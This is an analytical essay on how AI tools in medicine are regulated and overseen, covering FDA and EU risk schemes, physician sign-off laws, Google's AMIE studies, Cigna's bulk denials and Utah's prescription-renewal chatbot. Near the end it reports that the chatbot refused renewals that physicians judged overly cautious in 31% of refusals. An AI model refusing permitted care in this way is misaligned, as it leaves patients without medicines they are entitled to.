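This view follows the logic of ordinary device safety. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the axes to ISO 14971, the international standard under which makers estimate how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Harm becomes more likely as software becomes more autonomous, because fewer people are in a position to stop an error. The consequences axis corresponds to severity.

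FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a pointed recommendation less directive. The agency would assess conversations over their likely course, since a chat that begins with general information can end in advice to act. This would cover a conversation in which a doctor asks a general question about anaemia and then types in a patient's blood results.

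According to Crowell & Moring, however, FDA is considering placing functions that run laboratory tests, take measurements or process signals higher on the consequences axis, because users often cannot verify the basis for the results. It may do the same for functions aimed at patients. This does not fit well with Lenz's reading of the axes. If a user cannot check a potassium reading, an error in it is more likely to go unnoticed, but an unnoticed error is no more dangerous than it would be if the user could have checked the reading.

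The axes also don't settle which tools are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA acknowledges a range of healthcare uses, "some or all of which" may fall outside the focus of its device oversight, but does not say which. Innolitics adds that FDA thinks software agents for documentation may not be devices, a more lenient position than NHS England took on summaries. FDA also does not explain how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the three existing US device classes. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance came years after its 2021 action plan.

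The agency also has little experience with generative AI devices. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none using generative AI. Innolitics counts one, an UpDoc product that FDA cleared in December 2025. The two may define a generative AI device differently, since Innolitics describes the product as a conversation built around a fixed protocol, so the language model does not decide the treatment.

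### What commenters made of the axes

FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, and RAPS's *GenAI*, from a society of regulatory professionals, describes their advice as widely varied. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, AI developers and health systems, supported the basic idea and called the two-axis structure "a meaningful conceptual advance." But it doubted that two people would place the same product in the same position, and it asked for objective criteria and worked examples from different fields of medicine.

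The Chamber also wanted FDA to settle whether a function is a device, including under the Cures Act exclusions, before placing it on the axes. Otherwise, the grid could become a second classification system with no basis in statute. It also warned against abrupt jumps in the requirements, because makers would design around the boundaries "rather than around actual risk". Makers already seem to design around the boundary of device law. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with companies concentrating on administrative work and on following up established guidelines.

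The Chamber disagreed with the stricter form of the view over human review. It argued that the consequences axis should reflect the whole path from output to treatment, including whether a human reviews the output and how qualified that reviewer is. This is reasonable, since a tool that raises a topic for a patient's next appointment is safer than one that tells the patient to change a dose tonight. But a reviewer's presence and qualifications, though easy to list in a submission, do not show how many errors the reviewer stops.

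The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI, which should protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. This is the general principle behind the axes, but it leaves open where any particular tool belongs. Other groups representing providers have been more direct. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that they want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument supports the view because it shows that the clinicians expected to review the output doubt that they should be responsible for the assessment.

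### A five-level scale of autonomy

FDA's activity axis distinguishes carefully between kinds of information. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, concentrate on who has the authority to carry out an action. They propose five levels:

- **A0, informational support**
- **A1, advisory decision support**
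- **A2, human-confirmed execution.** The software prepares an action that is ready to carry out, and a person authorizes it before release.
- **A3, bounded delegated action.** The software acts within set limits without a person approving the case at the time.
- **A4, adaptive autonomous management**

Two boundaries matter most. The first is between A1, where the software gives advice, and A2, where it prepares an action that is ready to carry out, such as a referral that needs only a click. Liu and Liu require the authorization at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The second boundary is between A2 and A3. At A3, a clinician or hospital may have approved the arrangement in advance, but nobody has to approve each patient's referral before it goes out.

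The level applies to a specific task and action within a specific workflow, so one product can be at A1 for suggesting a diagnosis and at A3 for sending reminders. Liu and Liu propose that hospitals record what the software may do, and under what conditions, in a document modelled on a professional's scope of practice. A separate "autonomy safety case" would link those permissions to evidence from where the software is used, and the hospital would withhold, downgrade or suspend an action if its conditions were not met. Liu and Liu do not treat A4 as a goal, and accept that some tasks may be best left at A1 or A2.

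The level does not depend on severity, so a prescription for a skin cream and an order for clot-dissolving drugs are both at A2 if each waits for a doctor's approval. The safety case has to cover the difference in danger. The scale is also new, and Liu and Liu themselves call for independent tests of whether different assessors would assign the same levels and whether using the scale improves care.

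### The anaemia outputs on each scale

No authority has classified the hypothetical anaemia program, so these placements are estimates. They assume the maker intends the patient-specific outputs to help with diagnosis.

| Output | US criteria | EU class | FDA activity axis | Liu and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page on causes of anaemia | Not a device | Not a device | Non-directive | A0 |
| Guideline passage matched to the record | Non-device CDS | Probably IIa or higher | Non-directive, or action-directing if the passage urges referral | A0 or A1 |
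| Ranked list of causes | Non-device CDS | IIa or IIb, arguably III | Non-directive, unless one cause dominates | A1 |
| Stated diagnosis with recommended referral | Device, perhaps with enforcement discretion | IIb, arguably III | Action-directing, or action-taking if the software enters the diagnosis | A1, or A2 if the referral is ready to send |
| Referral order sent by the software | Probably a device under active oversight | IIb, arguably III | Fully autonomous, unless the chance to cancel counts as supervision | A3 |

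The US criteria and the EU classes differ most on the guideline match and the ranked list. A doctor can check both, so both probably stay outside device law in the United States. Both also use a patient's data to inform a diagnosis, which makes them devices in the EU and probably means a notified body must assess them. Their class depends on how far a regulator traces the possible harm. Bleeding in the gut of a 60-year-old sometimes comes from cancer, and a list that ranks poor absorption first could delay its discovery. A literal reading of Rule 11 could put such a list in Class III. A regulator that gives more weight to the doctor's freedom to investigate further would choose a lower class.

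The EU classes hardly distinguish the last two outputs, because a wrong diagnosis can do the same damage whether the software or the doctor sends the referral. For Liu and Liu, the largest change occurs between these two outputs, because the doctor no longer gives approval. FDA's activity axis also reflects this change. Rule 11 is therefore a much better test of what is at stake in a decision than of who controls it.

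FDA's consequences axis would add a complication, because the agency wants to count errors in both directions. Sending everyone with mild anaemia to a gastroenterologist would catch the bleeding, but it would also put many people through unnecessary tests and lengthen the queue for those who need them. A maker therefore could not put its program in a safe position simply by having it refer more people.

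### The burden on low-risk tools

Critics object that regulation by function also covers tools that do little more than a handbook. If software that finds a guideline passage needs an outside assessment, large companies can afford it, but a small developer or a university hospital may abandon the project. Doctors might then ask a general chatbot that has not been reviewed as a medical device.

Hospitals as well as makers want lighter rules. The American Hospital Association (AHA) has asked FDA to make permanent its flexibility for software that gives a single recommendation. The Chamber warns that a badly calibrated framework could keep useful tools from patients.

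Defenders of the view reply that duties can rise with risk. The general page on anaemia is either outside device law or at the bottom of every scale in the table, and under FDA's approach a low position on the grid would require less evidence. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells this kind of monitoring, welcomes the idea because pre-launch studies can bankrupt a company before it earns anything.

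The reply is persuasive for FDA's axes but less so for Rule 11. That rule places any software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in Class IIa or higher, however minor the condition, so a program that suggests a cream for poison ivy needs a notified body's assessment, just as a program for anaemia does. The Commission has proposed allowing more software into the lower classes, which suggests it accepts part of the criticism.

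The maker of a language model also can't easily guarantee that it will stay low-risk, because the model can move from reference to diagnosis at the next question. To qualify for the lighter regulation appropriate to a reference tool, the maker would have to show that the product still provides only reference information when a doctor presses it for more.

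## The view that a clinician must approve every output

A hospital can control what happens to a language model's output instead of trying to guarantee what the model will produce. On this view, every diagnosis, referral or patient message that software drafts must wait for a clinician's sign-off, however harmless the draft looks and however well the software has performed before.

Supporters base this view on the fact that diagnosis and treatment require a licence. A medical board can question a doctor, order retraining or take away the licence, but it can do none of this to a program. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (July 2026) states, "No software application holds a medical license." The signatories want medical boards to keep AI from practising medicine independently unless a physician is clearly accountable. They also complain that clinicians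 remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability.

Medicine also has a long practice of supervised work, in which a doctor in training takes the history and proposes a plan, and a senior doctor questions it, changes it and takes responsibility for it. Software could fill the junior role without requiring a new theory of who is in charge.

The practical argument is that a clinician has information the software lacks. In the anaemia case, a family doctor may remember that the latest kidney test was normal, and can ask the patient about black stools. Requiring approval gives the doctor a chance to use that information to catch a software error before it affects the patient.

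The comparison with junior staff gives this view less support than it seems to, because medicine has a much stronger tradition of holding doctors accountable than of having them approve every piece of other people's work. At the Boston clinic where Google tested its diagnostic AI on real patients, a senior doctor oversees the final plan for every urgent-care patient a trainee sees, but nurse practitioners work without direct physician oversight. Elsewhere, nurse practitioners and physician assistants may work independently, have their charts audited occasionally, or work under close direction. The argument from context also depends on who approves the output, since a reviewer who has never met the patient may know only what the software has passed on.

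### What medical bodies and AI companies ask for

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, takes the strictest position. In October 2025 it adopted a statement setting out a rule it calls "Physician-in-the-Loop", which requires a licensed physician, not just any user, to review AI outputs and keep "final authority over all AI outputs before they shape clinical care". Other professionals in a team should have input, but the physician keeps ultimate clinical responsibility. The WMA represents doctors, and its rule reserves this authority for them. The rule would fit poorly in clinics where nurse practitioners already diagnose on their own.

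The statement is also less absolute than its definition. In the preamble, the WMA accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, under human accountability, but it does not explain how that fits with physicians reviewing every output. It gives the physician final responsibility for diagnosis, yet wants developers and healthcare organisations to share legal liability.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the US bodies that license and discipline doctors. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) is professional advice, not law, but it indicates how a board might judge a complaint. Under the guidance, a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to explain why. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may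 be". A doctor who departs from the recommendation should document why and be prepared to defend the choice if the patient does badly.

That second duty could discourage disagreement, because a busy doctor has to write down a reason for rejecting the software's answer but only needs to have one in mind to accept it. FSMB does expect the record to reflect how the doctor used any AI result, which reduces this difference. When nobody can follow how the software works, FSMB does not require the doctor to explain it step by step. The doctor should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output and say why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care.

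FSMB's guidance assumed that a doctor would be present. In May 2026 the federation started a workgroup on tools that operate with little or no physician supervision, because companies were "testing the boundaries" of AI in diagnosis and prescribing. According to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), the group will also examine state "sandboxes", which let companies try new services under special rules, and will draft recommendations or model guidelines for medical boards.

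Two of the largest AI developers require human review in their terms of use. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a qualified person with authority to change a high-risk recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence where the law requires one for the underlying work. The user must also tell the affected person that AI helped produce the recommendation. The medical category covers diagnosing a condition, interpreting a person's symptoms or test results, and recommending or adjusting treatment.

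The policy exempts general information about how a condition or treatment works, provided it isn't applied to an individual's circumstances. This is close to the line between reference and diagnosis. A page on the causes of anaemia needs no review, but a statement that a particular patient is bleeding from the bowel does. Internal research and drafting are also exempt if they aren't the final recommendation, so a doctor can explore possible causes with the model and review only what goes to the patient.

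Anthropic also exempts decisions from review, where the law permits, if they are wholly favourable to the person, such as paying an insurance claim or approving care that a clinician has ordered. Partial approvals do not qualify. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* required review only for outputs shown to consumers, not for dealings between businesses. The current policy has no such limit and explicitly includes decisions on insurance coverage and medical necessity.

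OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, are shorter and looser. They forbid offering others an AI tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also forbid automating high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine and insurance without human review. "Appropriate involvement" could mean approving each answer, or designing the service and auditing samples of its work.

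These are contract terms, which the companies enforce by restricting or ending access. Neither policy sets a minimum time for review or requires a record of it. The terms also benefit the companies by making someone else responsible for the output. Under Anthropic's policy, the qualified person remains responsible for the output's accuracy.

### Laws that require or reward review

California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 2025. Under Assembly Bill 3030, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to a patient about clinical matters must include a notice that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a human. The law doesn't require a clinician to review the message, but the clinic can omit the notice if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it.

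Senate Bill 1120 covers health insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

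Texas Senate Bill 1188, a law mainly about electronic health records, took effect in September 2025. It lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment recommendations if they act within their licence and review the records the AI creates. They must also tell patients that they use AI.

Illinois went furthest, though only for therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or communicating therapeutically with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan, but a licensed professional must review and approve it. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

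Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Article 14 therefore does not yet bind the makers of these devices.

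| Rule | What triggers review | Who reviews | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Sending an AI-written clinical message without the AI notice | A licensed or certified provider | None specified |
| California SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or modifying care as not medically necessary | A physician or other licensed professional competent in the issue | Clinical reasons for a denial and, for the treating provider, the name of the person responsible; regulators may inspect the software |
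| Texas SB 1188 | Using AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | The practitioner who uses it | Review in line with the Texas Medical Board's record standards; no separate log |
| Illinois therapy law | An AI-drafted therapeutic recommendation or treatment plan | A licensed professional | Approval, in no set form |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Use of a high-risk system | People the hospital assigns, with suitable training and authority | Technical documents and automatic system logs; no sign-off for each output |

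Article 14 of the EU AI Act, often cited as requiring a human in the loop, supports the claim that a person must be able to intervene, but not the stronger claim that a doctor must approve each result. It requires people to confirm results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. A hospital using a medical device could comply by having trained staff who watch the system and can overrule it.

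The American rules come closer to this view but barely address the quality of review. AB 3030 gives the weakest incentive to review carefully, because a clinic can leave the AI disclaimer off a message by stating that someone read it, and the law does not require evidence. SB 1120 is more demanding because it lists what the reviewer must consider and requires the denial to name the person responsible. None of the five rules sets a minimum time for review or expressly requires a record of what the reviewer changed in the AI's output.

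### How g-AMIE holds back a diagnosis

Google has built a research system around this view, starting from AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language-model program that interviews patients by text and works out what might be wrong. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a version called guardrailed-AMIE, or g-AMIE, which may question a patient but may not give individual medical advice. The paper defines such advice as a diagnosis tailored to the patient, or a recommendation for treatment, tests, referral or a change in lifestyle.

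g-AMIE conducts the consultation in three phases. It first collects the main complaint, the history of the illness, other symptoms and background such as medicines and family history. When it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions to distinguish between them. It then summarises the patient's answers, asks the patient to correct the summary, takes final questions and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

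A second program, the guardrail agent, screens every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains individual advice, up to three times. The developers added it because a model trained to be helpful may give individual advice when a worried patient presses for an answer. When one patient actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and replied that it could not provide a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

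A third program then writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), possible diagnoses with reasons (assessment), and next steps (plan). The program also drafts a message to the patient with the diagnosis and plan.

All of this goes to a physician through a web page called the clinician cockpit, which Google designed with ten outpatient doctors. The page shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The physician can edit any part of the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no diagnosis from the system until the physician has made that choice.

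Physicians review g-AMIE's cases after the conversation, at a time that suits them. Vedadi and colleagues contrast this with Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes. Mo needs doctors on call whenever patients want to talk, whereas g-AMIE's cases can wait in a queue.

### The simulated-consultation study

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with patient actors and 60 invented cases. Half the cases involved conditions that physician associates are expected to diagnose or manage under British guidance, and half involved other conditions. Actors played each case three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians had to follow g-AMIE's rule against individual advice and write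 the same kind of note and message.

Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the cases in the cockpit. They did not know whether a person or a program had conducted the interview, and the researchers told them to act as though they were responsible for the patient. 19 independent physicians judged the results, and automated raters scored some measures against the known answers.

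| Measure | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct condition listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
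| Record sufficient for later care | 80.0% | 53.3% | 75.0% |

g-AMIE did better than both groups on most measures of diagnosis and note quality, and the patient actors preferred it. Its record on advice depends on how strictly one reads the rule. The raters found no consultation in which it definitely gave individual advice, but they did not clear one in ten. In a borderline example, it told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. Only one rater judged each consultation, and on earlier AMIE conversations three raters had agreed about 80 per cent of the time on whether a reply contained such advice. A rule that keeps software to history-taking therefore has a blurred edge of its own.

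The results for the approval step are much less encouraging. The overseeing physicians approved g-AMIE's message in 93.3 per cent of cases, but the independent evaluators judged only half of the physicians' decisions appropriate. In 43.3 per cent of cases the evaluators thought the physician had not edited the message properly, and in the remaining 6.7 per cent they thought there was too little information. In the human groups' cases, they judged at most 40 per cent of decisions appropriate.

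The physicians believed that about 40 per cent of the sections they reviewed, across all three groups, needed editing for a clinically significant reason. They often added tests or moved the patient to more urgent care. They also cut text, because g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the humans'. Yet in 93.3 per cent of g-AMIE's cases the edits did not improve the quality of the diagnosis, and in 21.7 per cent they made it worse. Edits tended to help in the human groups' cases. Some of this may be regression towards the mean, since a strong first draft has more room to get worse than a weak one. Reviewers and evaluators may also have disagreed about what makes a good note.

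The reviewing physicians did correct some errors. g-AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details at a rate of 12.5 per cent, slightly below the rates for the two human groups. In one case it missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that, on a closer reading of the cases, the physicians consistently corrected such details. The physicians seem to have been better at checking facts against the transcript than at improving diagnoses that were already good.

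Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40 per cent less physician time than a full text consultation, though this is a rough estimate because it compares this study with an earlier one. Physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the humans' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. The researchers interviewed seven of the overseeing physicians and learned that editing was mentally demanding. The physicians also wanted options beyond sending the message or requesting a follow-up, such as calling the patient, ordering tests and arranging emergency care.

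In Google's own summary, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Stutz and Harris (2025) caution that the workflow suits AI and that none of the clinicians had trained for it. Physicians in particular learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and are not used to withholding it. They conclude that the study probably underestimates clinicians considerably. The study also used actors, text and constructed cases with known answers, and Google's parent company funded it. It had no group of real clinic cases in which g-AMIE's output went out without physician review, so it cannot show how much harm the approval step would prevent.

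### Live supervision of 100 real patients

Google next tried AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, between April and November 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who had booked an urgent-care visit for a single new complaint. Each discussed the problem with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit. The researchers excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints.

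At the end of the chat, this version of AMIE gave the patient its diagnosis, worded tentatively, as something to discuss with the doctor. As a safeguard, an internist watched the whole conversation through a shared screen. The internist had to interrupt if the patient or others were in immediate danger, if the chat caused serious distress or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the internist spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

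None of the seven supervising physicians stopped any of the 100 conversations. They added something three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. This is reassuring, but a true stop rate of up to about 3 in 100 would still be statistically plausible, and clinic staff had already judged that these patients did not need emergency care.

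Of the 100 patients, 98 went on to their appointments. Eight weeks later, three internists reviewed the records to determine each final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases. The diagnosis was in the top three in 75 per cent and ranked first in 56 per cent. Evaluators who did not know the source of each list or plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's doctors in the quality of the lists or the safety and appropriateness of the plans. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value. AMIE's plans were for research only, and neither patients nor doctors saw them.

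The accuracy figures may slightly overstate AMIE's performance. The clinic received AMIE's list before each visit, so the list could have influenced the final diagnosis against which it was scored. This matters most for the 52 patients who had no test confirming their final diagnosis, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in that group.

The study also shows how easily a review step can fail for ordinary reasons. In 16 of the 60 surveys the clinic's doctors completed, the doctor had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. When a trainee saw the patient, the researchers sent the transcript to the trainee and not to the senior doctor responsible for the plan, because they could not predict which senior the trainee would report to. These patients still saw a clinician, so a missed transcript did little harm. If catching errors had depended on the doctor's reading,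 more than a quarter of the checks would not have happened.

Live supervision is stronger than g-AMIE's delayed review because a physician can step in at once and talk to the patient, but weaker because AMIE's suggestions reach the patient before anyone approves them. It also requires a physician to supervise every chat from start to finish, in addition to the one who sees the patient. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, present live supervision as one way to maximise safety in research and g-AMIE's approach as an alternative. They also note that the study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether AMIE improved care.

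### Bulk sign-off at Cigna

The best-known example of approval in name only comes from health insurance. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. Cigna used a program called PxDx to compare the test or procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two were not paired on the company's list, the program marked the claim for denial and passed it to a company doctor.

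According to the investigation, the doctors signed off the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, that it helped doctors get paid faster for common, inexpensive tests, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care because of them. The last point fairly distinguishes PxDx from a program that blocks an operation in advance, though a patient could still be left with the bill.

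In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California, alleging that it had denied them the individual review by a doctor they were entitled to. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and allowed others to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

Cigna's reply would be harder to defend today under SB 1120. The law covers any algorithm or software tool, whether or not it is called AI, and applies to reviews after treatment as well as before. A reviewer who has to consider the patient's history and circumstances cannot do so in 1.2 seconds.

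### How real review differs from approval in name only

Cigna's process formally met many of this view's requirements. The reviewers were doctors, the company issued denials only after they approved them, and it kept a record of each approval. The process differed from g-AMIE's cockpit in the conditions under which the reviewers worked.

Time is the easiest to measure. Reviewers who average 1.2 seconds per file cannot be reading the files, whereas g-AMIE's reviewers spent more than half as long as a full text consultation would have taken. A hospital that expects a doctor to approve 200 drafts in an hour allows 18 seconds for each, even if its policy requires meaningful review. Longer reviews are not necessarily better, though. g-AMIE's notes took longer to review partly because they were wordy and reviewers had more to cut.

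The reviewer also needs the sources behind the output. The cockpit shows the full transcript next to the note, so a physician can find the abdominal pain that the note left out. But the transcript contains only what g-AMIE asked about and the patient chose to mention. If nobody asked the 60-year-old about black stools, the reviewer can learn of them only from the rest of the record or by contacting the patient.

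Reviewers must be able to reject an output, and rejecting it should not be much harder than approving it. Anthropic's policy requires that they have the authority to change the recommendation, and g-AMIE's physicians could rewrite it or ask for another consultation. Those physicians complained about having only two choices. A doctor who wants one extra blood test may approve a mediocre message if the alternative is a new appointment. An employer can also make rejection harder by setting a productivity target or questioning doctors who disagree with the software too often.

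Finally, someone has to keep the draft as well as the approved version. The WMA asks for ways to track AI recommendations against final clinical decisions, which would let a hospital see how often its doctors change anything and whether the changes help. Vedadi and colleagues could tell that edits sometimes made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse only because they had kept both versions. A very low edit rate may mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them. To tell which, a hospital would have to check a sample of approved drafts independently, or test whether its doctors notice errors the hospital already knows about.

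## The view that proven tasks need no case-by-case approval

If a program does a defined task as well as the clinicians who would check it, making them approve every case takes time and money and may not make patients safer. On this view, clinicians should approve the program rather than each output. They would test it before use, check a sample of its cases afterwards and stop using it if its results got worse.

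Medicine already delegates some work without case-by-case approval. The tired 60-year-old's haemoglobin result came from a laboratory analyser, and no doctor confirmed the reading, because the laboratory calibrates the machine and regularly tests it with control samples. The comparison with AI is strongest for tasks that have a right answer and a known error rate, and weaker for open-ended diagnosis, although supporters of this view often cite trials of diagnosis.

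Approval can also add errors, because a reviewer may replace a correct output with a wrong one (a false override). Physicians' edits worsened about a fifth of g-AMIE's diagnoses. Approval improves care only if reviewers fix more errors than they introduce.

### AI alone and AI with a doctor

The best-known evidence comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, alongside their usual resources. Graders who did not know which physicians had GPT-4 scored their possible diagnoses, their evidence for and against each, and their next steps. Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to the physicians' scores. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt written by the researchers, scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians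 without it.

Later trials mostly repeated the pattern, but with a smaller gap. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google model on 302 difficult published cases. Clinicians did better with the model's help, but still worse than the model alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) gave 70 clinicians a system that compared their opinion with its own and discussed the differences. The clinicians' scores did not differ significantly from the AI's.

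| Trial | Measure | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Median reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Correct diagnosis among ten listed | 44% (with internet search) | 52% | 59% |
| Everett and colleagues, 2025 | Mean accuracy | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 90% |

The result was different for treatment decisions. In another trial by Goh and colleagues, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

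These models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher. But the cases favour any model, because someone has already asked the patient the right questions and recorded the answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested models with and without that help. Given the full text of a medical scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. When nearly 1,300 members of the public worked through the same scenarios, those using the models named one less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than those using their usual sources. Users often left out important details.

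A program that works without a clinician depends on what patients tell it, so its score on written cases is a poor guide to its safety. A program designed to interview patients may do better, as AMIE did at the Boston clinic, though a physician watched every conversation there.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

The view has much better support in eye screening. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks, but many miss them. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first device to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at a family doctor's clinic photograph both eyes. The software then outputs either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to retest in 12 months, and it prompts staff to retake the photographs if the quality is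 too low.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the software on 900 people at ten primary care sites. Its results were compared with those of an independent reading centre that had more detailed images. The software detected 87 per cent of the people with more than mild disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 91 per cent of the others. The trial had set minimum acceptable figures in advance, and FDA knew the miss rate when it authorized the device.

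An AI eye exam that misses one case in eight may still be better than a referral if many patients would never have seen a specialist. In the ACCESS trial (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI exam at their diabetes clinic or a referral for a conventional exam. Everyone in the AI group completed the exam, compared with 22 per cent of the referral group within six months.

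The task is unusually easy to define because the software checks one kind of photograph for one disease and can return only a few results. A specialist then examines the people it refers. Even for this task, removing the doctor has a drawback, since a specialist might notice glaucoma or another condition that the software does not check for.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing this view. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions, under a programme that lets officials waive state laws for approved AI trials. The Utah Department of Commerce argues in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that quick renewals reduce missed doses and free clinicians for other work.

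The chatbot can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192, including drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The chatbot may not handle controlled drugs or change a treatment, and Doctronic left out injectables.

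Accounts of the planned review differ. Fortune (2026) reported that a doctor would check the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and a 10 per cent sample after that. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes doctors reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 retrospectively. In both accounts, the chatbot must build a record before it can renew prescriptions without prior approval.

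Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months:

| Chatbot's decision | Share of requests | Physicians' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | First reviewer agreed in 91% of cases; first or second reviewer agreed in 97% |
| Do not renew | 28% | Agreed with 69% of clinical escalations; thought 31% overly cautious |

The method behind the 97 per cent agreement rate favours the chatbot. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had wanted more information, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. About 3 per cent of the recommended renewals satisfied neither reviewer, and those would have gone to a pharmacy if prior approval had not been required.

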